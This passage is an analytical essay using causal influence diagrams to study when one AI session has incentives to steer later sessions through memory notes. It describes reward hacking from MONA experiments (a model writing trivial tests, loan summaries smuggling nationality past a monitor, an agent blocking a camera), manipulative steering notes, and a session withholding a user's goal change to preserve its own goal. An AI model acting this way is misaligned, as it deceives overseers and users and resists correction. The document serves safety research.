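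Logs of past use can be misleading even about memories that the system does retrieve, because the user's question affects both which memories are retrieved and how hard the task is. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a simulated example of such confounding, unrelated to memory. In the logs, the first option has an average reward of 0 and the second 0.375. When an experimenter assigns the options, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.3, so the option that looked worse in the logs is better.

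Behnam and Wang's remedy is to reserve a few places in the retrieved text for memories chosen at random with known probabilities. They spread these exposures evenly, so with 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 candidate memories, each memory appears five or six times. Independent draws would leave about a third of the memories with fewer than five appearances. The method raised the probability of ranking a needed memory above an unneeded one from 0.54 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. When they estimated a memory's effect separately for each question, the figure reached 0.78 on that same question. However, no way of averaging over past questions predicted which memories would matter for new ones, which a system must predict to decide what to keep. The improvement is modest, and the method measures only how much the current reader gains from a memory, not how much a better reader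 could gain.

### What software can check

*PyCID*, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams, automates part of this analysis. PyPI's *Causal Influence Diagram library*, an overview of an early version, lists methods for computing optimal policies and analyzing incentives in single-decision diagrams. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*, a later release added a function that computes the value of information as a number. Van Merwijk and colleagues then implemented their criterion for soluble diagrams with several decisions. PyCID can therefore confirm that the note is requisite when session 1's rules are given, and that it becomes immaterial when session 2 also sees the user's words.

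The two-session diagram with a free write lies outside that criterion because it is insoluble. The library's code was last changed in September 2023, according to an Ecosyste.ms record synced in September 2025, so it predates the 2024 results on insoluble graphs. Without a graphical test, one has to fill in the numbers and compare the best policies with and without the link. For one-bit notes and replies, this means checking sixteen pairs of writing and reading rules. If the note had ten bits and the reply still had one, session 2 alone would have 2 to the power 1,024 deterministic rules.

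## When a write is chosen for its effect on later sessions

Session 1 chooses the note that session 2 reads. The score session 1 maximizes determines whether it has reason to prefer one note over another because of what happens later. Suppose from here on that session 1 replies A1 = S and that session 2 trusts the note, so A2 = M1. The write, W1, is then the only open decision, so the results for diagrams with a single decision apply.

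### The instrumental control incentive

An *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive for short, exists when a decision affects utility through a particular variable. The definition uses one counterfactual inside another, which *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) explains with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we ask how students would have done on the test if the lecture had stayed offline but attendance had been what it would have been with the lecture online.

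Everitt and colleagues apply this to utility. Let X_d be the value that a variable X would have taken if the decision had been d, and let U(X_d) be the total utility if X took that value while the decision itself stayed as it was. When the agent observes o, it has a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The alternative would then change the agent's expected utility through X alone, leaving aside everything else the decision affects.

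In the running example, suppose session 1 maximizes R1 + R2 and the user prefers detailed answers, so S = 1. The only optimal rule writes 1, and the total is 2. If session 1 had written 0, the store would have held 0. If we put that 0 in the store but leave session 1 unchanged, session 2 replies 0 and the total drops to 1. Because the total changes, session 1 has a control incentive on the store. If session 1 maximizes R1 alone, the same change leaves R1 at 1, so session 1 has no control incentive on the store.

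Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, a different decision would leave X the same, and if none leads from X to a utility node, changing X would leave utility the same. In both cases the two expectations are equal, whatever probabilities and utilities the model uses. To prove the converse, they show how to build, for any graph with such a path, a model in which the expectations differ.

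In the two-session diagram, the path W1 → M1 → A2 → R2 passes through the store and session 2's reply, so the graph admits a control incentive on both. The user's preference, S, is not on the path. An earlier definition counted every variable an agent would benefit from changing. Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. A system's work might likewise be easier if every user wanted brief answers, but no note in this diagram can change what the user wants.

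### Which scores create the incentive

The path criterion is a published result, but its applications in the table below are unpublished. The table covers seven scores that a developer might have session 1 maximize.

| What session 1 maximizes | Path from W1 through M1 to that score | Control incentive on the store possible? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | none | no |
| R1 + λR2, with λ not zero | W1 → M1 → A2 → R2 | yes |
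| One project score U that depends on both replies | W1 → M1 → A2 → U | yes |
| The scores of k sessions, starting with session 1 | the path to R2, and similar paths up to Rk | yes, if k is at least 2 |
| R1 plus a grade G for the note, given when session 1 writes it | none, because W1 → G bypasses the store | no |
| R1 plus a grade G from someone who reads the store | W1 → M1 → G | yes |
| A rating Q of session 1, collected after session 2 | W1 → M1 → A2 → Q | yes, if session 2 affects the rating |

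In the second row, λ is the weight that session 1 gives to session 2's score. Suppose session 1 can write a *steering note* with instructions for session 2 on how to handle the user. Writing it takes effort away from the reply, which lowers session 1's expected score by 0.1. Session 2 follows the note, which raises session 2's expected score from 0.6 to 0.9. The note therefore changes session 1's total by 0.3λ − 0.1, so writing it increases the total when λ exceeds one third.

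At λ = 0.2, session 1 does better without the note, yet it still has a control incentive on the store. The definition counts only the effect through the store, which is worth 0.06, and leaves out the 0.1 that session 1 loses by another route when it writes the note. So a control incentive can exist even when acting on it would leave session 1 worse off. The graph contains even less information, because it has the same path to R2 for any nonzero λ. It looks the same whether λ is 0.01, 1 or negative, though a negative λ means session 1 would gain by making session 2 do badly.

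A project score has no explicit weight on later sessions to inspect. Suppose a project succeeds only if both sessions do their parts, and the two succeed independently. The steering note lowers session 1's probability of success from p to p − 0.1 and again raises session 2's from 0.6 to 0.9. The note raises the project's chance of success if 0.9(p − 0.1) is greater than 0.6p, which is true when p exceeds 0.3. If p is 0.8, for example, that chance rises from 0.48 to 0.63. A developer who scores only finished projects can thus give session 1 a strong reason to write such notes without deciding how much later sessions should count.

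When session 1 counts more later sessions, a smaller weight on each is enough to make the note worth writing. If the note lasts and raises the scores of ten later sessions by 0.3 each, it is worth writing once the weight on each of them exceeds 1/30. With a discount that multiplies the weight by γ for each further session, and with no last session, the benefit adds up to 0.3γ/(1 − γ), so the note is worth writing once γ exceeds 1/4. A discount leaves some weight on every later session, however distant, while a window gives zero weight to sessions outside it. If session 1 counts only three sessions and the note makes a difference only in session 5, there is no path from session 1's write to any score it counts.

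If the grader sees the note as session 1 submits it, the grade rewards what looks good before the software shortens or filters it. A grader who opens the memory file instead rewards what is left afterward, so session 1 has reason to write a note that gets past the filter. In both cases, the path from the note to the grade bypasses session 2's reply. But if the grader opens the file only after session 2 has edited it, the path becomes W1 → M1 → W2 → M2 → G, and session 1 has reason to influence those edits.

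Grading the note when session 1 writes it resembles a redesign that Everitt and colleagues propose for a system that recommends posts. If the system's reward is the number of clicks, it has a control incentive on the user's opinions, because posts that stir strong emotions may make the user's clicks easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, which removes the path through the user's opinions. That model must predict what the original user would click, ignoring any change of opinion that earlier posts caused. Similarly, a grader of notes would have to judge how well a note serves the user as they are now.

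A late rating labeled as session 1's can also depend on session 2. Suppose a user rates session 1 a week later, after session 2, and the rating equals 0.8 times R1 plus 0.2 times R2. The steering note lowers the R1 term by 0.08 and raises the R2 term by 0.06, so it lowers the rating by 0.02. It would raise the rating if session 2's share were above a quarter. The delay itself is harmless if the rater sees a saved copy of session 1 and knows nothing about session 2.

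### Honest notes and manipulative ones

Two steering notes might each carry a penalty of 0.1 and raise session 2's expected score from 0.6 to 0.9. One records that the user prefers brief answers. The other is an instruction for session 2 to talk the user out of asking hard questions, because hard questions lead to low scores. Both notes affect the score along the same path and by the same amount, so the analysis above gives them the same control incentive.

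By definition, a control incentive on the store depends only on whether utility changes through the store, not on whether the note is true or the user would object to it. Finding one is therefore no evidence of manipulation. For the same reason, a developer who removes the path to discourage manipulative notes also removes the reward for useful ones.

To tell the two notes apart, the analyst needs a more detailed diagram. The analyst can add a node for whatever the system should leave alone, such as the questions the user decides to ask, and calculate how much of each note's effect passes through it. That amount is zero for the honest note and most of the 0.3 for the other. Everitt and colleagues do something similar in their recommender diagram, which has a separate node for the user's influenced opinions. The analyst must know in advance what to protect, because a diagram without that node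 shows only a higher score.

### When session 1 maximizes only its own score

If only R1 counts, session 1 scores the same whichever note it writes, even though the note determines whether a session 2 that trusts it replies correctly. Session 1 therefore has no reason either to mislead session 2 or to be accurate. If writing carries even a small penalty for effort, session 1's best policy is to write nothing, so a developer who wants good notes must either instruct session 1 to write them or grade the notes.

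A session can also affect later ones without having any reason to. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the later version of Carey, Langlois and colleagues' paper, introduces the *impact incentive* to describe which variables an agent will affect, whether it intends to or not. Suppose the store keeps full transcripts, session 2 relies on session 1's recorded reply, and the reply that scores highest in session 1 contains a flattering exaggeration. Every optimal policy then puts the exaggeration in the store, and session 2 treats it as a fact. Session 1 has no control incentive on the store, because no path leads from its reply through the store to R1. It still affects session 2, because its own score rewards the exaggeration.

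The separate note is a milder case. Any note is optimal under R1 alone, so session 1's effect on session 2 depends on whatever else shapes the note.

A session may also use the store for its own purposes. If session 1 rereads its notes before replying, as it might during a long task, the graph contains the path W1 → M1 → A1 → R1 and admits a control incentive on the store, even though no later score counts. Session 2 may then inherit abbreviations or half-finished guesses that session 1 wrote for itself. To tell whether session 1 has reason to steer session 2, one should therefore look for a control incentive on session 2's reply, A2, and not only on the store.

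### MONA, the closest published case

The nearest published analysis concerns steps within a single task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. It aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where a system earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient alone. For instance, an early step might make a later evaluation easier to pass. A manipulative steering note would do this across sessions.

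Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards, possibly discounted. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place. In a state s, the system picks the action a that maximizes

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If we read each step as a session, r^I corresponds to R1, and r^A to a grade that the note receives when session 1 writes it.

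Farquhar and colleagues draw one causal influence diagram for ordinary training and another for MONA. They prove that when an agent under ordinary training chooses the action at step i, which leads to state s_i, it has a control incentive on s_i and on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent has a control incentive on s_i, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on anything later.

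The proof applies Everitt and colleagues' path criterion twice. In ordinary training, the action leads to s_i, then to each later state in turn, and each of these states leads to its reward. All these rewards are utility nodes, so every state and reward from step i onward lies on a path from the action to a utility node. Under MONA, the later rewards are not utility nodes for this action, and no utility nodes lie downstream of them. The only two remaining paths go from the action through s_i, one to the immediate reward and the other to the approval.

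The path criterion shows only which incentives are possible in a graph, but the theorem is worded as if the agents must have them. This makes little difference to the result that matters most for safety, which is that an incentive can't exist if its path is missing.

The theorem applies to memory with two adjustments. First, the state right after session 1 includes the memory file, so if the overseer's approval depends on that file, MONA leaves a control incentive on it, as in the table's row for a grader who reads the file. Second, the proof's paths go directly from state to state, but the path from a note to a later score runs through session 2's reply. We therefore hold session 2's behavior fixed, because otherwise the reply might ignore the note.

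### What approval leaves in place

Under MONA, the agent still has reason to influence whoever approves its actions. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will lead to good outcomes. They also expect this kind of single-step hacking to become more likely if the agent is allowed to explain its action before the rater judges it. So a session that writes a note for a grader has reason to make the note look useful, and an accompanying explanation could help.

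MONA does not discourage planning for later steps as long as the overseer can see why the plan is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy for the whole task if the approval equals the return an optimal policy would go on to earn. They also prove that MONA does at least as well as a given expert if the approval equals the return that expert would earn. In the steering-note example, if a grader correctly foresees a gain of 0.3 and awards that amount, the award exceeds the 0.1 that session 1 gives up by writing the note, so session 1 writes it, as it would if R2 counted in full. If the grader forecasts only session 2's score, the manipulative note earns the same approval as the honest one.

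The difference is that MONA gives the agent no reward for setting up strategies the overseer would not have thought of, whether they are harmful or just brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make it difficult or impossible to match "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until the game was over. They consider this limitation too severe for current systems and present MONA as preparation for more capable ones.

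Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the behavior never occurs. If the steering note raised session 1's own score by 0.1 instead of lowering it, session 1 would write it regardless of its effect on session 2. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can set up a reward hack by accident if the set-up also increases short-term reward, so they cannot prove that short-sighted training rules out any class of hacks. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search, because long strategies that look good while doing harm are hard to find by chance.

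Farquhar and colleagues also describe an intermediate approach in which the agent counts the rewards of the next M steps and an overseer's approval accounts for what comes after. This is like the window of k sessions with a grade at the end, and it is harder to analyze than either extreme. If each session counts its own score and the next two, session 3 takes session 5's score into account when it acts, and its actions affect a score that session 1 counts. Rewards beyond session 1's window can therefore influence it indirectly. They consider these indirect effects hard to predict, though probably more benign than the effects of optimizing the whole sequence.

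### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In each, both methods used the same rewards but differed in how far later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem, and then for the share of its own tests that its code passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Both models tried this hack during training, but only the ordinarily trained one learned to rely on it. Over ten runs per method,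 ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. This made the experiment less natural, and they believe it subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

The second setting has almost the same structure as the two-session diagram. A model summarized a loan application, and the same model then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the rewarded decision matched nationality every time and cash flow 70 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, so a model that ignored nationality could average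 at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor almost never penalized either model. To find out why, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the rewarded decision the same. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change. The ordinary model's summaries therefore carried information that its second step was not meant to use. The results were similar across five runs per method.

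In the third setting, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes into a hole. It earns a point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The agent is supposed to push in one box, after which a camera sees it and ends the episode. It can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues based approval on each position's value under a policy that behaves as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera, and longer horizons made blocking more common. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

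The hack here takes many steps, and one version of the task varied its length by requiring up to three boxes to block the camera. The longer the hack, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The same should hold for a window of sessions, but a developer would have to guess how many sessions the shortest harmful strategy takes.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact rates from the data released for a neural-network version of this experiment. Ordinary training ended with 91.5 percent hacking and 7.7 percent intended behavior, while training with MONA ended with 0.0 and 99.9 percent. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and the policy unlearned the hack. This suggests that MONA works at least partly by changing what training rewards, since steering exploration away from the hack could not alone have helped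 an agent that already used it.

Training may not find every high-reward strategy. In a fourth experiment, left out of the main results, two agents competed in a series of auctions, each with the higher spending limit in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the learning set-up.

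### Approval that depends on outcomes

The results above relied on approval that did not depend on what happened later. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, and used the score of that model's decision as the approval. The summary writer was still trained with MONA, but the reward hacking returned, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

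The path criterion explains this result. The approval now lies downstream of the frozen model's decision, so a path runs from the summary through that decision to the summary writer's own utility. The two-session diagram with a fixed, trusting session 2 has the same path. A fixed reader can't adapt to the writer, but the writer still has an incentive to exploit how the reader already behaves.

Ordinary training seems to have gone through both stages. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the trained model's second step with a frozen model and measured how much the reward fell. Early in training it fell only a little, so the summaries already worked on a model that had not learned to interpret them. Later it fell more, as the trained model's second step got better at using what the first step wrote.

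Between these kinds of approval lies a range of others, which Farquhar and colleagues order roughly from safest to least safe:

- The overseer approves actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally.
- The overseer predicts how useful an action will be, on the assumption that the agent carries on. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it in the main experiments.
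- The overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward and say nothing about the reason.
- The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and approves the action according to the result.
- The agent itself finishes the task in a simulator, which gives up most of the benefit.
- The overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

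A developer could grade memory notes in any of these ways. The second is to have a grader read the note and predict its usefulness. Running a test session with the note and scoring the reply is close to the loan experiment that failed, even if nobody uses that reply. A learned critic, a model trained to predict later scores, can also bring later outcomes into the present score, though this is harder to see.

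Heath tried to fill in part of this range by replacing the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers trained to predict intended and hacking behavior. The best run had no hacking but only 11.9 percent intended behavior. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it anything.

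## Later sessions as fixed environment, same agent or separate agents

Session 1's note can change session 2's score only by changing session 2's reply, which session 2 chooses. The analysis of control incentives above handled this choice by assuming that session 2 trusts the note. The same note in the same diagram can be worth half a point or nothing, depending on what we assume about session 2.

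In their overview for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of applying single-decision results to a problem with several decisions. One is to assume that every decision but one follows a fixed policy. The other is to treat the whole policy as a single decision that sets all the rules at once. A third option, from game theory, is to treat each session as a separate player. The results for the running example below come from direct calculation.

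### Session 2 as a fixed environment

On the *fixed-environment reading*, A2 becomes a chance node with given behavior. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) mentions this as an established way to reduce several decisions to one. Session 1 still replies A1 = S, so its only open decision is the note.

Suppose session 1 maximizes R1 + R2. If session 2 reads the note literally or in reverse, session 1 does best by writing it to match, and the total is 2. If session 2 always replies 0, the total is 1.5 however session 1 writes the note, so session 1 has no control incentive on the store. The graph is the same in all three cases.

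Most readers follow the note only some of the time. If session 2 follows it with probability q and otherwise guesses, its expected score is 1/2 + q/2 with an accurate note and 1/2 with a note that is always 0. The difference is q/2, so session 1's incentive to write an accurate note grows with q.

The drawback is that other policies often adapt. Value of information and control incentives both involve hypothetical changes to the environment, such as adding an observation or giving the agent more control. Everitt and colleagues ask why the other policies would stay fixed under such changes. Response incentives are an exception, because they concern changes made after the agent has chosen its policy.

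Suppose a software update makes the store hold the opposite of whatever session 1 writes. If session 2's policy is fixed at A2 = M1, session 1 should start writing the opposite of the preference. If session 1's policy is fixed at W1 = S, session 2 should start reversing the note. Either correction works alone, but if both sessions correct for the update because each assumes the other won't, session 2 acts against the preference every time.

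Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision criterion only when no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention. A user's one-time edit to a memory file meets this condition if both sessions keep the same decision rules. A lasting change to the store, followed by more training, may not meet it.

They also warn that extra information can make an agent worse off when other agents know about it. Suppose session 1 decides whether to leave its half-finished work for session 2, and both sessions earn 0 if it doesn't. If it does, session 2 can either finish the work, which earns each session 1 point, or drop it and guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Session 2 earns 1.5 points if the guess is right, and session 1 loses a point whether it is right or wrong.

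If session 2 doesn't know the answer, guessing is worth 0.75 to it, so it finishes the work instead, which gives session 1 a reason to leave the work for it. If session 2 can look the answer up, it prefers the certain 1.5, and session 1 foresees this and leaves nothing. Access to the answer therefore lowers session 2's payoff by a full point, although it seems to raise it by half a point when session 1's behavior is held fixed.

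### All sessions as one policy

On the *joint-policy reading*, one choice covers the rules for A1, W1 and A2. Each decision has four deterministic rules, so there are 64 combinations. Two combinations reach the maximum of 2, one with literal notes and one with reversed notes. The writer and reader can't use different codes by accident, because the same choice sets both rules.

According to Everitt and colleagues, this approach works only with a single agent. It fails when session 1's score is R1 and session 2's is R2, because the policy then has no common total to maximize.

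Even with a single agent, we lose track of which decision an incentive belongs to. Suppose we draw the policy in the example as a node, Π, with arrows to A1, W1 and A2. One path runs Π → A2 → R2, and another runs Π → W1 → M1 → A2 → R2. Both pass through session 2's reply, A2, so the graph admits a control incentive on A2. The first path only means that session 2 chooses its own reply, and it would still be there if the developer switched memory off. The second path is the relevant one for concerns about one session steering another, but finding a control incentive on A2 doesn't distinguish between the two paths.

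Looking at the store instead helps, because only the write leads to it in this diagram. But if a system saves full transcripts, session 1's reply also leads to the store, so the analyst again can't tell which decision is responsible.

### Sessions as separate players

Koller and Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams*, in which every decision and every utility belongs to a particular agent. On the *separate-agents reading*, each session is one of these agents. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) develops the game theory of these diagrams. An agent's policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give the agent more utility, given what the other agents do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent is playing a best response.

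One of Hammond and colleagues' examples resembles the two-session diagram. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy by nature, decides whether to go to university. A hiring algorithm then decides whether to offer a job based only on whether the worker went. The company cares about the worker's temperament, not the degree. Temperament corresponds to the user's preference, the degree to the note, and the job offer to session 2's reply.

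The worker's best rule depends on how the company treats graduates, and the algorithm's best rule depends on which kind of worker tends to study. Hammond and colleagues record such dependencies in a *relevance graph*, which has an arrow from each decision to every other decision whose rule may matter to it. Here the arrows form a loop. When both sessions maximize R1 + R2, the two-session diagram has the same kind of loop between W1 and A2, which is why it is insoluble. The first reply, A1, lies outside the loop.

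Seeing what an earlier agent did can remove the loop. In another of their examples, two driverless taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, so it doesn't need to know the rule the first one followed. A note listing which files session 1 changed can work the same way. A note about what the user wants is more like the degree, because its meaning depends on the circumstances in which session 1 would have written it.

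In the running example, suppose the sessions are separate players but both maximize R1 + R2. There are six equilibrium pairs of deterministic writing and reading rules. Two are the codes from the joint-policy reading, which give a total of 2. In the other four, session 1 always writes the same bit and session 2 always gives the same reply, for a total of 1.5. Neither session can gain by changing its rule alone, because session 2 would ignore an informative note and the note session 1 currently writes contains no information.

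If each session maximizes only its own score, session 1 is indifferent between all notes. Any rule for writing the note can then be part of an equilibrium in which session 2 responds as well as it can. The total score is between 1.5 and 2, depending on how much the note reveals.

How we model session 2 matters more when the sessions' scores are opposed. Suppose session 1 maximizes R1 − R2, so it gains when session 2 fails. If session 2 is fixed and takes notes at face value, session 1 writes the opposite of the preference and session 2 scores 0. If session 2 is a separate agent that adapts, it would learn to reverse those notes, and session 1 would then gain by changing them again. In every equilibrium the note is uninformative, and session 2 ignores it and has an expected score of 1/2.

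| How session 2 is modeled | What session 1 maximizes | Session 1's note | Expected R1 + R2 | Control incentive on the store? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, follows the note | R1 + R2 | W1 = S | 2 | yes |
| Fixed, ignores the note | R1 + R2 | any | 1.5 | no |
| Fixed, follows the note | R1 − R2 | W1 = 1 − S | 1 | yes |
| Same agent, rules chosen jointly | R1 + R2 | either code, matched by session 2 | 2 | yes |
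| Separate player maximizing R1 + R2, informative equilibrium | R1 + R2 | either code, matched by session 2 | 2 | yes |
| Separate player maximizing R1 + R2, uninformative equilibrium | R1 + R2 | the same for every user | 1.5 | no |
| Separate player maximizing R2 | R1 | any | 1.5 to 2 | no |
| Separate player maximizing R2 | R1 − R2 | uninformative | 1.5 | no |

For separate players, the last column shows whether session 1 could change its own score through the store, with session 2's equilibrium rule held fixed.

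Notes can stay informative even when the sessions' interests differ, if the penalty for false notes is large enough. In the job example, university is harder for a lazy worker, so a degree can be evidence of temperament. Suppose session 1 earns R1 plus 0.3 whenever session 2 replies 1, whatever the user prefers. If session 2 trusted its notes, session 1 would always write that the user wants detailed answers, and session 2 would be right half the time. If a checker deducts 0.4 for each false note, session 1 does better to write the truth, but a deduction of 0.2 is too small to change what it writes.

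### How an uninformative pair can last

Some Nash equilibria are implausible, and Hammond and colleagues adapt two standard ways of ruling them out for use with influence diagrams. A *subgame perfect* equilibrium must also be an equilibrium in every part of the game that players can solve on its own. In the taxi example, the second taxi might try to keep the first away from the expensive hotel by threatening to stop there regardless. But once the first taxi has stopped there, the second earns 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 at the expensive one, so the threat isn't credible. Only one of the three equilibria without randomization is subgame perfect.

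This test doesn't discard the uninformative pairs in the running example. W1 and A2 form a loop, so any part of the game that can be solved separately contains both or neither.

An equilibrium is *trembling hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in which every player sometimes makes mistakes, as those mistakes become rarer. Hammond and colleagues describe two governments whose algorithms decide whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both equilibria, but mutual restraint is not trembling hand perfect because it stops being a best response if the other side might attack by accident.

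The uninformative pairs pass this test because it requires stability under at least one pattern of mistakes, not all of them. If session 1 occasionally writes the wrong bit, equally often for both kinds of user, the note still carries no information about the preference. A different pattern of mistakes would break the equilibrium. Suppose session 1 means to write 0 for everyone but mistakenly writes 1 for 2 percent of users who want detail and 1 percent of users who want brevity. A note of 1 then doubles the odds that the user wants detail. Session 2 gains slightly by following the note, which gives session 1 a reason to write accurately.

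A developer who wants the best joint policy can get stuck at the same point by improving one rule at a time, a method called single policy updating. Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001) treats the kind of problem that arises when sessions lack information from earlier ones. If the developer starts from an uninformative pair of rules, changing only the writing rule or only the reading rule doesn't help. The search stops at 1.5, although changing both rules together would give 2.

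In the basic example, the search can escape if session 2 is even slightly more likely to follow the note than not. If session 2 replies 1 with probability 0.51 after a note of 1 and 0.49 after a note of 0, session 1 does best to write W1 = S, and session 2 then does best to follow the note. But suppose writing a note in session 1 lowers the score by 0.1, and session 2 follows a note with probability q and otherwise guesses. A note is then worth writing only if q/2 exceeds 0.1, which means q must be above 0.2. If the search starts at q = 0.1, session 1 stops writing. Session 2 then never sees a note, so changing how it would respond to one doesn't affect the score. The search stays at 1.5, although writing notes and following them would score 1.9.

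In soluble diagrams, working backwards from the last decision can avoid the problem, as van Merwijk and colleagues do in their proof. For diagrams with loops, Hammond and colleagues work backwards through the parts of the game and solve all the decisions in a loop together, using Gambit, a program for solving games. In the running example, this means comparing the four rules for A1 separately from the sixteen pairs of writing and reading rules, which leaves 20 cases to check instead of 64. The game Gambit must solve grows exponentially with the number of decisions in the loop and the variables they observe, so a long chain of sessions with such a loop would soon become hard to solve exactly.

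### When a later decision passes the influence on

The path criterion for control incentives requires only a directed path from the note to the score. When that path passes through a decision, it also matters whether the observation is useful for making the decision. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a man decides whether to water his lawn after seeing a weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. He gains nothing by controlling the newspaper, because its only path to the grass passes through his watering decision, and its arrival doesn't help him decide whether to water.

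Carey and colleagues state, roughly, that an agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to bring about an outcome only if a directed path leads from one of its decisions through the variable to the outcome. Wherever the path enters another of the agent's decisions, it must do so through a material observation.

In the running example, the path from the note to R2 enters A2 through the store. The store is worth half a point to session 2, so the condition holds. If session 2 also sees the user's preference, or has an unrelated task, the store is immaterial and the condition fails. The path still exists, so applying the path criterion alone would not reveal the difference.

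Carey's thesis also adapts a definition of intent from earlier work. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if some worse choice would do at least as well if the agent's effect on that variable were guaranteed anyway. The steering note lowers session 1's score by 0.1 and raises session 2's expected score from 0.6 to 0.9. If session 2's score counts in full, writing the note is better by 0.2. If session 2 were certain to act as though it had read the note, not writing it would be better by 0.1. By this definition, session 1 therefore writes the note to influence session 2's reply.

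Intent in this sense depends on a model of the agent's beliefs, whereas a control incentive depends on a model of reality. If session 1 wrongly believes that session 2 follows its notes, it can intend to steer session 2 without having a control incentive to do so.

Carey and colleagues' condition concerns an agent's own later decisions and assumes they are optimal, but a frozen model may obey notes that it would do better to ignore. Suppose session 2 can see a bit, T, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and has to report it. The frozen model reports T correctly after a note of 0 but always replies 0 after a note of 1. An optimal reader would ignore the note and always be right, so the note is immaterial. The frozen model, however, is right only half the time after a note of 1.

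If session 1 maximizes R1 + R2, it has a control incentive on the store and acts on it harmlessly by never writing 1. If session 1 instead earns R1 plus a point whenever session 2 replies 0, writing 1 raises that second part of its expected score from 1/2 to 1 and lowers session 2's expected score from 1 to 1/2. An analyst who checked only whether the note was material would miss this. If the developer retrained session 2 on its own score until it ignored the note, session 1 would no longer have a reason to write 1.

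### Notes that change a later session's goal

A note can also change what session 2 is trying to achieve. Suppose session 2 aims for accuracy unless its notes include an instruction to aim for speed. If it aims for accuracy, it scores 0.9 on accuracy. If it aims for speed, it scores 1 on speed but only 0.6 on accuracy. While session 1 is aiming for accuracy, the user tells it that speed matters more from now on. Session 1 must decide whether to record this.

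| Goal by which session 1 judges session 2 | Goal session 1 expects session 2 to pursue | Value without the note | Value with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever goal the notes name | The goal the notes name | 0.9 | 1 |
| Accuracy | The goal the notes name | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy, whatever the notes name | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first row, session 1 has reason to record the new goal because speed is easier to score well on. It would have the same reason even if the user had never asked for that goal.

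In the second row, session 1 has reason to leave the user's request out. Its objective is *time-inconsistent* here because a later session may pursue a goal that session 1 doesn't share, and session 1 takes this into account. Carey describes the same concern about AI systems that resist correction. A system is usually more likely to achieve a long-term objective if it keeps pursuing it, so it may have an incentive to keep its present one.

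In the third row, session 1 plans as though session 2 will keep the old goal, ignoring the arrow from the recorded goal to session 2's reply. This is a fixed-environment reading with a deliberately inaccurate model of session 2. Session 1 therefore has no reason to change or protect session 2's goal.

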